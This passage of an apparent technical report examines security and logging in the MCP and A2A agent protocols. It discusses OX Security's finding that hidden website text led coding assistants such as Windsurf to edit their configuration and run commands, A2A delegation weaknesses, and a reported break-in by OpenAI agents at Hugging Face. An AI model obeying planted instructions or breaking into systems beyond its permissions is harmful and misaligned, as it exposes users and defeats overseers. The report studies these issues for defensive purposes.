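The authorisation rules don't cover local servers, which have a separate weakness. A client starts a local server by running a command from its configuration, and MCP's software kits run whatever command they receive. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the client reports an error, but only after the command has run.

On 15 April 2026 the security company OX Security published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, which called this a critical flaw at the core of MCP. Its researchers found applications that let outsiders change the configuration through a web page, and others whose filters they could get around. They also found that hidden text on a website could induce some coding assistants to edit the configuration. They ran commands on six live services, and nine of eleven MCP registries accepted their test entry.

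flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists four changes that OX proposed. Clients would run only servers described in a manifest, a file that states in advance what the server is and how to start it. The software kits would block high-risk programs by default, and developers would have to set a flag to accept commands assembled from outside input. Registries would require manifests signed by developers whose identity the registries had verified.

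Anthropic declined to change the protocol. According to OX, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*, Anthropic considered the launch method a secure default and input checking the developer's responsibility. Zealynx, paraphrasing second-hand, says the position rests on the host process, the application that starts the server. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from bdtechtalks, reports that LangChain and Microsoft also called the behaviour expected, mainly on the grounds that a universal standard should not restrict what developers can run.

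There is a good case for Anthropic's view, because a local server is a program and something has to start it. Every major programming language has a function that starts programs, and an application that lets strangers supply the command is unsafe whichever function it uses. Smimite, who audited his own MCP server after the disclosure, concluded that the technical finding was narrower than the headline, since it concerns only commands from untrusted sources. OX's figure of 150 million downloads is weak evidence of how many applications accept such commands.

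One of OX's own findings also weakens the case for a list of permitted programs. The application Flowise already had such a list, and the researchers got past it because a permitted program could start others. Many local servers need a general-purpose program of this kind to run.

OX also has a strong argument. Different teams repeatedly made the same mistake, which suggests that leaving the check to each team doesn't work. Developers had patched only three of the ten affected products in OX's table by the time of publication. A change to the official kits would have reached many applications as they updated. An unsafe configuration often harms people other than the developers who could have prevented it, so the developers may have too little reason to act.

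A manifest rule would help most if clients refused every server without one, but then every existing local server would stop working until somebody wrote its manifest. Stein's 19,388 published servers include an unknown number of local ones, and some have no active maintainer. If clients accepted old servers without a manifest, attackers could present their own servers as old.

The flag that OX Security suggested would be a much smaller burden. But the kit receives a command as plain text, which doesn't show whether a developer or a stranger wrote it. Either every developer would have to set the flag, and most would probably copy it from an example without thinking, or developers would have to recognise the danger themselves. The flag would still warn people who currently get no warning, which seems worth a small inconvenience. For manifests, the maintainers could start with new servers.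 They adopted a bundle format for installing local servers in 2025, according to Model Context Protocol's project blog, and clients could trust servers outside such a format less each year.

### Consent that the protocol cannot see

Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) reports that the November revision of MCP calls for explicit user consent before a client installs or starts a local server. But OX says that the coding tool Windsurf changed its own configuration without showing the user the edit, then immediately ran the new command. OX found other coding tools vulnerable too, but Windsurf was the only one in which the attack needed no action from the user.

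The specification can place this duty on the client's developer, but the protocol cannot enforce it. A tool call has no field for approval, so a server cannot detect whether the manager read a warning. When a client launches a local server, there is no second party that could refuse, since the server doesn't exist until the command has run.

Labels on tools help only a little, because the server's developer writes them. A careful client can use a "destructive" label to decide when to ask the user for consent, but a dishonest developer can label a tool that deletes files as read-only.

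Companies can now take some of these decisions away from individual users. An extension that the maintainers declared stable in 2026 lets an organisation grant access to MCP servers through its own identity system, so the servers are already connected when employees first log in. This probably makes access easier to withdraw, because the company controls it in one place. It also means an employee's agent may have access to a service the employee never agreed to connect.

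Kale (2026), who has built agent systems on MCP for two years, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July revision moved security enforcement from the protocol to developers and the machines they run. He is right that the revision gives developers more to check, but the protocol had never enforced consent, so there was little consent enforcement to move.

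### A2A with every safeguard switched on

A2A's maintainers had an unusually good opportunity to strengthen security in version 1.0. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* explains that the release changed how programs recognise different types of message, so developers had to revise all the code that reads them. Developers could have implemented a new compulsory check during the same revision.

Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found in *A2ABREAK* that version 1.0.0 still leaves most critical security controls voluntary, expressing them as SHOULD or MAY. Even the signature on an Agent Card is optional, although it is the only way to verify an agent's identity when another agent discovers it.

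The researchers then asked what could go wrong if everyone followed every requirement and recommendation and switched on every optional safeguard. They used a language model to turn the specification into 929 structured statements, from which they built a map of an A2A exchange with 37 states and 76 transitions. They searched the map for sequences of permitted messages that would defeat one of the specification's security goals, and found eleven weaknesses.

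A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier, but no rule ties the identifier to the client that created it. Another authenticated client could therefore add tasks to the conversation and see its accumulated contents. If the supplier's agent passes the basil order to a wholesaler's agent, the wholesaler can verify the supplier but not the restaurant behind it, and a dishonest agent in the middle can collect credentials that others forward. Agents also describe their own skills, and nobody has to confirm those descriptions before sending the agents confidential work.

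Human reviewers confirmed 73.3% of the framework's findings, which fits eleven out of fifteen. That is a reasonable result for an automated search. A language model given only the specification produced nine candidates, and all failed review. But the researchers analysed the specification and did not test live agents, so a company may well check who owns a conversation even though the specification doesn't require it. A buyer cannot assume that a product avoids the eleven weaknesses just because it is said to comply with A2A.

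Lotfi and colleagues reported the problems with conversations and delegation chains to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on changes to the specification. Those changes will have to reach software kits in six languages. The JavaScript kit did not support version 1.0 until four months after the maintainers froze the specification, and the kits also keep a mode for working with version 0.3.

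### What old software still exposes

MCP's maintainers took four months to add authorisation, eight more to recommend a safer form of registration, and another eight to deprecate DCR. That is fast for a protocol, but these dates only show when the maintainers published the rules. HTTPS, for example, was specified long before most websites used it. Zhou and colleagues did not report how many servers accepted metadata documents, so there is no comparable measure of how quickly servers are adopting them.

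Updating a client does not protect its user from the main flaw they found, because the attacker registers a new client directly with the authorisation server. The danger lasts until the authorisation server closes or restricts registration. Closing registration cuts off every client that supports only DCR, and under the specification newer clients also fall back on DCR if an authorisation server offers nothing better. Under the policy, neither clients nor authorisation servers have to change before July 2027.

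Owners can reduce the risk sooner by accepting only return addresses that match an approved list, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. This would stop an attacker's website from registering but still allow older desktop clients that return to the user's own computer. A new web-based client would have to ask the owner for approval, the manual step DCR was supposed to remove.

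## Logging formats for agents, 2024 to 2026

While MCP's maintainers were tightening its authorisation rules, they decided to drop its logging feature. They pointed developers to OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for recording what software does as it runs. OpenTelemetry's format for AI agents is unfinished, and companies have less reason to agree on it than they did on MCP.

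### Why logs settle differently

A tool call fails if the client and server use different field names, but logs still work when each company chooses its own. The restaurant can store a tool's name under `tool` and the supplier can store it under `function_name`, and each can still search its own records. In Arthur's model, r is close to zero for a company that reads only its own logs, so each company can keep the field names it prefers indefinitely. Shared names become valuable when a company changes its monitoring product, or when someone has to reconstruct an event that involved several companies.

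The company that pays for a log is also often not the one that needs it. Suppose, with invented figures, that detailed records of its agent's work would cost the supplier $500 a year and save its engineers $300 of time. The restaurant has a 2% chance each year of a dispute in which the records would be worth $20,000 to it, or $400 a year on average. The records are worth $700 in total, but the supplier counts only its own $300, so it keeps cheaper ones. The restaurant could offer to pay the difference, but only if it knew the records were missing, and the supplier may not want to keep proof of its own mistakes.

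A program can fairly easily rename mismatched fields in old records years later, but it can't restore content that was never logged. The greater danger of a late standard is therefore that companies will build their budgets, storage and privacy notices around records that contain too little.

### What OpenTelemetry records

OpenTelemetry's basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a name, a start and an end. Spans that belong to the same job share a trace identifier, and each span also holds the identifier of the span that caused it, so software can arrange them as a tree. Other details go into named fields called attributes. The project's semantic conventions specify the attributes' names and meanings.

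The conventions for generative AI cover calls to models and the steps around them. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, lists operations for creating an agent, invoking one, planning and executing a tool, along with separate conventions for MCP clients and servers. The restaurant's agent might produce this span for the basil search:

```text
name:                   execute_tool search_inventory
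trace ID:               7c1e5a90d3b24f6889ab0c4d2e6f1357
span ID:                5b8d20e4a1c7f936
parent span ID:         e20c7b4419d6a358
start:                  2026-10-05T09:14:03.120Z
end:                    2026-10-05T09:14:03.204Z
gen_ai.operation.name:  execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name:       search_inventory
```

The trace and span identifiers are the two long values in the `traceparent` field that the agent sent with its request. The span does not contain the words "fresh basil", because instrumentation that follows the conventions records prompts, model outputs, tool arguments and tool results only if somebody turns this on. Wang, whose employer TrueFoundry sells monitoring software, considers this a better default than treating prompts as ordinary diagnostic text, since they often contain personal or business data. A default trace of the restaurant's order would show that the agent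 called a purchasing tool and how long the call took, but not that the order was for forty kilos.

The names are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company that tracks the conventions, reports that version 1.41 required the tool's name in the title of each tool span. The same version split the span for invoking an agent into two, one for calls to a remote agent and one for an agent in the same program. Greptime considers the core concepts settled but found no public date for a stable version. In June 2026 the project moved the generative AI conventions to their own repository, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice directs readers there. According to Wang, the new repository was still marked "Development" on 21 August and had no official release.

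Old and new names also coexist by design. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* advises developers whose instrumentation follows version 1.36 or earlier not to change what it emits by default. Users who want the newer names have to set an option. This protects companies whose dashboards rely on the old names, but two programs that follow the advice can label the same fact differently. For example, some records identify the model's supplier with `gen_ai.system` and newer ones with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so an investigator who searches for only one name will miss the records that use the other.

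Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal for agent traffic on the Kubernetes platform, names two rival schemas. OpenInference, which the monitoring company Arize uses in its product Phoenix, is older than OpenTelemetry's AI conventions. OpenLLMetry, from Traceloop, extends OpenTelemetry. The proposal recommends converting records in both schemas to the OpenTelemetry names as they pass through a collector. Because this conversion is easy, the rival schemas can survive for a long time without doing much harm, unlike rival tool protocols.

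### A delegated order, span by span

Suppose the restaurant's agent asks the supplier's agent for basil over A2A, and the supplier's agent reserves the stock by calling a tool on a warehouse's MCP server. If all three companies use OpenTelemetry and pass the identifiers on, they produce five spans (with shortened identifiers here):

| Who records it | Operation | Trace | Span | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
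| Restaurant | Run `kitchen-manager` | 7c1e | a1 | none |
| Restaurant | Ask the supplier's agent for basil | 7c1e | b2 | a1 |
| Supplier | Run the supplier's agent | 7c1e | c3 | b2 |
| Supplier | Execute `reserve_stock` | 7c1e | d4 | c3 |
| Warehouse | Handle the call to `reserve_stock` | 7c1e | e5 | d4 |

Starting from the warehouse's entry, an investigator can follow the parents from e5 back to a1 and find the restaurant's original job.

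The identifier has to cross two company boundaries. It crosses the first in an HTTP header and the second in MCP's `_meta` block. According to Openlayer's documentation, A2A's software kits use ordinary HTTP, so standard tracing tools can add the header for the sender and read it for the recipient. For the `_meta` block, MCP's July 2026 revision fixed the names of three trace fields, `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. According to Model Context Protocol, without a written rule some developers might have prefixed `traceparent`, and the traces would no longer have connected. Several kits already used the plain names, so the rule mostly formalized existing practice. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to editors, reserves the same three names so that its messages work with existing MCP software.

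Now suppose the supplier's gateway removes headers it does not recognise. The supplier's agent receives no trace identifier, so its tracing library starts a new trace, say 92fe. The last three spans belong to 92fe, and c3 has no parent. The order still goes through, and nobody gets an error message. The restaurant has a record of a request to the supplier, and the supplier and the warehouse have a complete record of an order with no visible origin. If the supplier took forty orders for basil that morning, investigators have to use time and quantity to work out which one came from the restaurant's request.

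The A2A task identifier could reconnect the two halves if both companies logged it. The second boundary has no such backup. If the supplier's agent reads the identifier from the header but its MCP client never copies it into `_meta`, the warehouse's entry can't be linked to the rest of the trace. The `id` of the MCP request doesn't help because clients can reuse it. Under the July revision, a client whose response stream breaks must send the request again with a new `id`, even though the warehouse may have already reserved the stock. Kube Agentic Networking recommends keeping one trace identifier across retries so that an investigator can see that the two requests belong together.

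### MCP hands logging to others

MCP's own logging feature lets a server send messages to the client while handling a request. Each message has one of eight severity levels, from `debug` to `emergency`, and may contain any JSON data. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) forbids the server to send these messages unless the client asks for them in the request. It also forbids personal identifying information in the messages and lets the client decide whether to keep them. The feature was therefore never suited to recording who approved an order, since the messages may not include the person's name.

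In April 2026 Kurtis Van Gent, an MCP contributor, proposed deprecating logging and two other features of the protocol. In *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, Van Gent (2026) argues that established tools already do the job better and that severity levels and log messages add work for everyone who writes a client or server. He rejects turning the features into extensions because software development kits would then need new code to handle their absence across several protocol versions. Jaiswal (2026) also calls logging redundant in *MCP 2026-07-28*, a migration guide for the Agentic AI Foundation.

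The maintainers accepted the proposal, and under MCP's deprecation policy they cannot remove the feature before 28 July 2027. Van Gent had promised that the messages themselves would not change during that period. But a separate proposal in the same release removed `logging/setLevel`, the command clients used to choose how much detail they wanted, so clients that relied on it already had to change. The official Python kit warns developers when they use the feature. It uses a type of warning that Python displays by default, because developers can miss the usual type for years.

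Local servers are supposed to write instead to standard error, a text stream separate from a program's normal output. The client can capture this stream because it started the server, but the text has no agreed fields. OpenTelemetry is the replacement for structured records. The Model Context Protocol release candidate describes how a trace can begin in the user's application and follow a tool call through the server to whatever the server calls next.

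Van Gent wrote that logging has minimal security implications. That is fair for the old feature, which held little that an investigator could use. But the change affects who receives the record. The old feature sent the server's messages to the client, while with OpenTelemetry each company sends its spans wherever it chooses, normally to its own monitoring system. A restaurant that wants to see the warehouse's spans has to ask for them.

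A2A has an optional extension that returns some of this information to the requester. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's traceability extension, in which an agent produces a `ResponseTrace` that lists its steps, each a call to a tool or another agent. If the second agent also supports the extension, its steps can appear nested inside those of the first. With this extension, the restaurant could learn that the supplier's agent had called `reserve_stock`. If the warehouse's agent did not support the extension, the restaurant would see only that the supplier's agent had called the warehouse's agent.

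Aion documents a different A2A extension with the same name. It passes a trace identifier along with a request and does not require the recipient to send anything back. A buyer who asks whether a supplier's agent supports traceability could get a truthful yes without learning which extension the supplier means.

### Debugging records and evidence

Engineers keep traces to find faults and slow steps. The same data has to meet higher demands if an investigator, an insurer or a court needs it to establish what happened in a particular case, possibly against the interests of the company that kept the record.

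The first issue is completeness, because busy services often keep only a sample of their traces, which is enough to find a slow database. If the three companies in the basil order each keep 10% and choose independently, all three will have kept the trace of a given order only one time in a thousand. The flag at the end of the `traceparent` field, `01` in the example, indicates to the next system whether the sender recorded the trace. If all three companies follow the flag, the chance rises to one in ten. That is still poor for an investigator, who usually cares about one particular order.

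A complete record can also mislead. In an example from a Kube Agentic Networking proposal, an agent tries to delete a customer's data and a gateway blocks the request. The gateway's span shows an error, but the agent's span for the same call has the status OK. Someone with only the agent's log could conclude that the data had been deleted. The proposal adds attributes for the gateway's decision and the rule behind it, because OpenTelemetry had none for the outcome of a permission check.

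Tamper evidence means that later changes to a record can be detected. A common method adds to each entry $e_i$ a fingerprint that also covers the one before it:

$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to match with different data. Changing the entry for forty kilos to four would change its fingerprint and every later one. But the supplier owns the log and could recalculate all of them. To guard against this, it has to regularly give the latest fingerprint to someone outside its control, such as its customers. Even then, the method cannot show that an entry was true when the supplier wrote it. OpenTelemetry's conventions describe fields but do not provide such a chain, and *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) found no tamper-evident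 log in MCP or A2A.

Engineers rarely need a trace after they fix the fault, so a company may delete it within weeks, but a customer may take months to notice a wrong charge.

Attributing an action to a responsible person is harder, because the conventions identify agents, models and tools rather than people. Kube Agentic Networking suggests recording the user who delegated authority to the agent as a `user.id` in `baggage`, the third of MCP's trace fields. It also proposes that systems use this value to decide access. Aion advises developers to treat user-defined baggage as untrusted input, which seems right across company boundaries because any sender can write any name there. Even a genuine `user.id` shows only who delegated authority to the agent, not who approved a particular action.

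In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan divide the causes of incidents into three groups: the system itself, such as its training data; its context, such as an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page; and the agent's reasoning, such as a misunderstood request. To tell these apart, they say, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. They note that public incident reports usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning.

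The basil order could have gone wrong in any of these ways. The model may have been bad at arithmetic, the inventory server's reply may have contained a planted instruction, or the agent may have misread the manager's request. A default OpenTelemetry trace would look the same in all three cases because it leaves out the content that would distinguish them. The framework comes from safety engineering and does not measure how often each kind of record would settle a case, but this case clearly depends on the missing content. After OpenAI agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026, the research group METR used records of the agents' messages to estimate how many agents had taken part.

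### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires some companies to keep records they would not otherwise keep. Its logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but would not normally apply to a kitchen's ordering agent.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put their name on it, to keep the automatic logs they control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Article 26 places a matching duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system.

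The Act does not prescribe field names or a common trace identifier. Article 26 covers only logs "under their control", so if a recruiter's agent asks another company's agent to check an applicant's qualifications, the recruiter has to keep its own log but does not have to obtain the other company's. The Act requires logs to identify the people involved in verifying a result only for remote biometric identification, where a system recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces.

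Two standards are meant to turn these duties into engineering requirements. ISO and the IEC are writing ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes its contents as common capabilities, requirements and an information model, which describes the data a log holds and how the parts relate. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing prEN 18229-1. Its draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on choosing which events to log, on storage and retention, and on protecting the log. The draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970, parts of which will become requirements of the European standard.

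*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the division follows a 1991 agreement to avoid duplicate work. ISO supplies the technical content, and the European standard links it to the Act. Once the European Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's official journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duties. Providers can also comply in other ways.

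### Will the law arrive before the format settles?

Under Article 113 of the Act as adopted, the duties were due to start in August 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for the products. These are the relevant dates:

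| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2026 | Voting closes on the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 |
| May 2026 | CEN and CENELEC circulate prEN 18229-1 for comment |
| By June 2026 | ISO/IEC 24970 reaches its final draft |
| 14 June 2027 | Expected publication of the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 |
| 28 July 2027 | MCP's maintainers may remove its logging feature |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties start for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
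| 2 August 2028 | Duties start for AI in regulated products |

The first date comes from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). The expected publication date comes from iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a catalogue entry from when the draft was still out for comment, so the date may have changed. If it holds, companies will have less than six months between the European edition and the first duties, which leaves little time for any company that waits for the final text before designing its logs.

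OpenTelemetry is not in the table because it has set no date. Its names will probably settle through use before December 2027, even if the project hasn't declared them stable by then, because monitoring vendors already support them and MCP now refers developers to them. Which names a company uses should matter little for compliance. The published scopes of the two formal standards cover what a system must be able to record, and a company could presumably meet those requirements with OpenTelemetry's names, OpenInference's or its own.

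A trace needs approvals, tamper evidence and named responsibility to serve as evidence, but no standard format has emerged for these. Companies have shown little sign of agreeing on one unprompted. The law could still come before an industry standard, and a clause on protecting logs may give vendors a reason to build protections they can then sell to everyone.

There are two reasons to expect less. The duties cover only high-risk systems, which excludes most agents in restaurants, offices and online shops. Article 111 also generally exempts systems that went on the market before the start date, unless their design changes significantly. The postponement gave standards bodies another twelve to sixteen months to finish, but it also gave companies that much longer to sell systems that may never need the new logs.

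### Privacy, trade secrets and storage

A log detailed enough for an investigator will contain personal data. The log of a recruiter's agent would include the applicants' CVs, the questions the agent asked about them and perhaps its reasons for rejecting them. Anyone who broke into the log would find all of this in one place. MCP's ban on personal information in log messages and OpenTelemetry's opt-in rule both respond to this risk. European data protection law also requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need.

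Kube Agentic Networking suggests storing a fingerprint of each prompt instead of the text. Someone can use the fingerprint to check whether a prompt produced later is genuine, but if nobody kept the original, the fingerprint can't be used to find a planted instruction. Short text can also be guessed from its fingerprint. A kitchen uses perhaps two thousand ingredients, and a computer can calculate all their fingerprints in an instant and look for a match, so the developer has to mix in a secret random value before calculating the fingerprint.

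A better compromise is to keep the content in a separate encrypted store that few people can open, and to put only its fingerprint in the chained log. The company can then delete an applicant's CV when the law requires it and leave the fingerprint in place, so the chain still passes its check. After the deletion, investigators will still have a sound record of when things happened, but very little to explain why.

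Trade secrets are a harder objection to answer for agents that work across companies. The A2A specification lets agents keep their plans and tools private. A full `ResponseTrace` would show the restaurant which warehouse its supplier buys from, and the restaurant might then buy there directly. But a supplier can keep a record without showing it to customers. It could store its own spans under the shared trace identifier, give the restaurant a fingerprint of them with each order, and open the spans only to an investigator after an accident. This protects the secret and still prevents the supplier from changing the record unnoticed. It assumes that someone can make the supplier open the record, which for most agents today means a contract or a court.

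Whether agent logs cost too much to store depends mostly on how a company stores them. An agent usually resends the whole conversation to the model at each step. If a job has 100 steps and each adds 4 kilobytes, logging every prompt in full takes 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 20,200 kilobytes, or about 20 megabytes. Logging only what each step adds takes 400 kilobytes, about a fiftieth as much, and the company can still rebuild the full prompts from that.

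A company that runs 1,000 such jobs a day and keeps the records for 180 days would store about 3,600 gigabytes with full prompts, or 72 with additions only. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, it would pay about $73 a month to store full prompts and $1.44 to store only additions. Monitoring services charge far more because they also index the data for fast searching, but a record that someone may need once in six months can sit in slow, cheap storage. The staff time to redact these records, control access to them and answer deletion requests will usually cost more than the storage.

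## The 2026 redesigns and how much can still be changed

The revision that deprecated MCP's logging feature in July 2026 also removed the opening step of every MCP connection, and the specification included no transition period. If MCP's users were as firmly locked in as Arthur's model allows, we would expect the maintainers to have avoided such a change or users to have ignored it. Large companies adopted the change within days, but much less is known about other users.

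### One search, before and after

Under the November 2025 revision, a client had to send an `initialize` request before it could do anything else. As Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, points out, the server could then create a session, though it didn't have to. With the access token and routine headers left out, the restaurant's basil search looked like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1

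{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":1,"method":"initialize",
 "params":{"protocolVersion":"2025-11-25",
           "capabilities":{"elicitation":{}},
           "clientInfo":{"name":"kitchen-manager","version":"2.3"}}}

POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2025-11-25
MCP-Session-Id: c4c8-0110

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":2,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"search_inventory",
           "arguments":{"query":"fresh basil"}}}
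```

Between these two requests, the server replied with the session's identifier and the client confirmed that it was ready. The search request doesn't list the client's features, because the server was supposed to store them.

Sessions caused trouble for companies that ran several copies of a server. When one copy held a session in its memory, requests in that session failed if they reached another copy. The company had to either send all of a client's requests to the same copy or keep all sessions in a shared database.

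Since July, the same search takes one request:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: search_inventory
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":1,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"search_inventory",
           "arguments":{"query":"fresh basil"},
           "_meta":{
             "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion":"2026-07-28",
             "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities":{"elicitation":{}}}}}
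```

Any copy of the server can answer a request, because the request contains everything the server needs to know about the client. Model Context Protocol requires every server to support a new operation, `server/discover`, which returns the protocol versions and features the server supports. Clients may call it first or skip it.

Servers can still keep information between calls. If an order at the restaurant takes several calls, a tool can return a `basket_id`, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The maintainers found this worked better than hidden session data because the model can see the identifier. The server has to check that the caller owns the basket, since a model or an attacker could supply someone else's identifier.

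### How a server asks for confirmation

Before July, a server that needed an answer from the user sent its question over a connection that the client held open. Now the question is part of a reply. If the restaurant's agent tries to order forty kilos of basil, the process is as follows:

1. The client calls the ordering tool.
2. The server replies with `input_required`, a question such as "Order 40 kilos?" and a block of its own notes called `requestState`.
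3. The client puts the question to the manager.
4. The client sends the original call again, with the answer and the unchanged notes attached. Any copy of the server can now complete the order.

This made it easier for some servers to ask for approval. Supabase, a database company, ran its MCP server without sessions, so it couldn't easily ask users anything. Supabase's head of product says in the Model Context Protocol release announcement that the company's tools will now be able to confirm the cost of a new project with the user, or check before running a query that would delete data. The revision also requires that servers ask questions only while handling a request from the client, which earlier versions only recommended, so every question can be traced to something the user or the agent started.

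The new method lets a client alter the state a server has saved, and developers need to guard against this themselves. In the Model Context Protocol release candidate's example, a server asks whether to delete three files and stores their names in `requestState` using base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. A dishonest client could get approval for those files, replace the names, and resend the call. The server can detect the change if it signs `requestState`.

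### The new rules on change

Before removing the handshake, the maintainers had also abruptly removed batching, which put several requests in one message, three months after adding it in March 2025. Large companies had the opposite complaint. At a meeting of maintainers in New York in March 2026, they called having to support old versions indefinitely "corrosive tech debt".

*Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026) proposed rules to address both complaints, and the maintainers adopted them with the July revision. The version on the Model Context Protocol's site classifies each feature as active, deprecated or removed. To deprecate a feature, a contributor must submit a proposal that gives the reasons and explains how to migrate. Any replacement must already be active when the deprecation takes effect.

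The feature then stays in the specification for at least twelve months after the release of the revision that deprecates it. The maintainers can shorten this to ninety days if a flaw cannot be fixed in place and either attackers are exploiting it or someone has published a security advisory about it. Removal requires a separate decision. It does not need a second proposal, although the release candidate had said it would.

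The calendar determines when users will actually see a removal. In November 2026 Model Context Protocol announced that it would publish revisions every March and September. The policy's dates, listed in Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), therefore work out like this:

| Feature | Removal allowed from | First planned revision after that |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP with SSE, the original remote transport | Three months after the policy became final, so by the end of October 2026 | 30 March 2027 |
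| Logging, Dynamic Client Registration and two other features | 28 July 2027 | 28 September 2027 |

Unless the maintainers use the security exception, they cannot remove any feature first deprecated in July 2026 before July 2027, and on the current schedule they will not remove any before late September 2027. They can remove the old transport earlier because they had already declared it deprecated in 2025. But the July announcement promised it a "year-long offramp", so developers are left with conflicting information about how long they have to migrate.

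New functions will usually start as extensions. Each has its own name, version and maintainers, and works only when both client and server declare support for it. Long-running tasks moved from the core to an extension, and developers who had used the experimental version had to rewrite their code. An optional feature can still impose conditions. For example, a draft extension for transferring files, published in November, calls for the application to get the user's approval before it sends a file, or to follow the agent's policy if no user is present. If a client does not declare support, the server should leave out the file tool or offer an alternative.

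Proposals that change the protocol now also need a matching test before they can become final, which makes it harder to publish a rule that no program can follow. The same tests determine which software kits qualify for Tier 1, the project's highest rating. But because the tests apply to the kits, a developer can still use a fully conforming kit to write a server that never asks for approval.

The maintainers write that they do not intend breaking changes to be the norm. They expect programs built for the July revision to adopt later ones without rewriting their connection code. This will help developers, but July 2026 may therefore have been the last convenient time to rebuild the core. Proof of human approval, for example, would probably have to start as an extension that clients can leave out.

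A rule can still become stricter in stages. Authorisation servers don't yet have to name themselves in their responses, but according to the release candidate, clients will be expected to reject responses without the name in a future version. This gives the owners of old servers time to prepare, and the same approach could work for an approval field. It would be slow, because proposals for a regular release must be final two and a half months beforehand. A proposal that misses the mid-January 2027 deadline has to wait until September.

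### A2A 1.0 and mixed versions

A2A's maintainers made their own breaking changes in version 1.0, which they froze in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation lists the differences from what developers would have read in 2025, including these:

| | Before 1.0 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | `message/send` | `SendMessage` |
| A task in progress | `working` | `TASK_STATE_WORKING` |
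| Text in a message | `{"kind":"text","text":"40 kg basil"}` | `{"text":"40 kg basil"}` |
| Where to reach an agent | One address, in `url` | An ordered list, in `supportedInterfaces` |

The change in the third row affects the most code. Programs used to read `kind` to identify the type of content they had received, and now they must check which field is present.

Companies upgrade at different times, so old and new programs have to work together for a while. Suppose the supplier has moved to version 1.0 and the restaurant has not. The supplier's agent reports `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`, but the restaurant's program is waiting for `completed`. If its developer programmed it to reorder after an hour without an answer, the restaurant will order twice and end up with eighty kilos of basil. The official kits have a compatibility mode that prevents this mismatch, but only for companies that use the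 kits and turn the mode on. The JavaScript kit took four months to catch up, and the foundation advises developers to plan around that delay.

Version 1.0 also added a way to list tasks. Before that, a client that lost a task's identifier lost track of the work. MCP, by contrast, removed task listing in July because without sessions there was no safe way to determine which tasks a client should see.

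Lotfi and colleagues found that A2A's maintainers left most of the protocol's security controls voluntary. Lock-in cannot explain this, because so few companies yet depended on A2A that the maintainers were able to change nearly every message.

### Who has moved since July

Nobody appears to have published how many servers and clients have moved to MCP's July revision, or how many still use the older transport. Guo and colleagues' count of clients using SSE dates from 2025. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed about 640 active servers on the open internet, but its scans took place in July 2026, too early to show a migration. The maintainers' policy allows them to deprecate a feature because hardly anyone uses it, but it also states that the project has no shared usage data and will rely on the word of those who maintain the kits.

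The available evidence comes from companies that adopted the revision early. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* reports that GitHub updated its server before the official release and Cloudflare supported the revision on the first day, and concludes that "the ecosystem adopted it almost immediately". But the foundation hosts the protocol, and its article names about a dozen companies without counting how many servers or clients had adopted the revision. By its own account, even Anthropic, which created MCP, was still rolling out support in its Claude products on release day.

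The revision makes it easier to count how many servers and clients have migrated. Researchers could send `server/discover` to the 7,973 remote servers that Zhou and colleagues found and record the versions each one lists. Clients are harder to count because only server owners see their requests. But every request now includes its protocol version, so GitHub or Cloudflare could publish each version's share of their own traffic. Until someone collects these numbers, we know from the July revision that the maintainers can change the core and that well-staffed companies can keep up, but not whether most users have migrated.

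### Why large companies moved quickly

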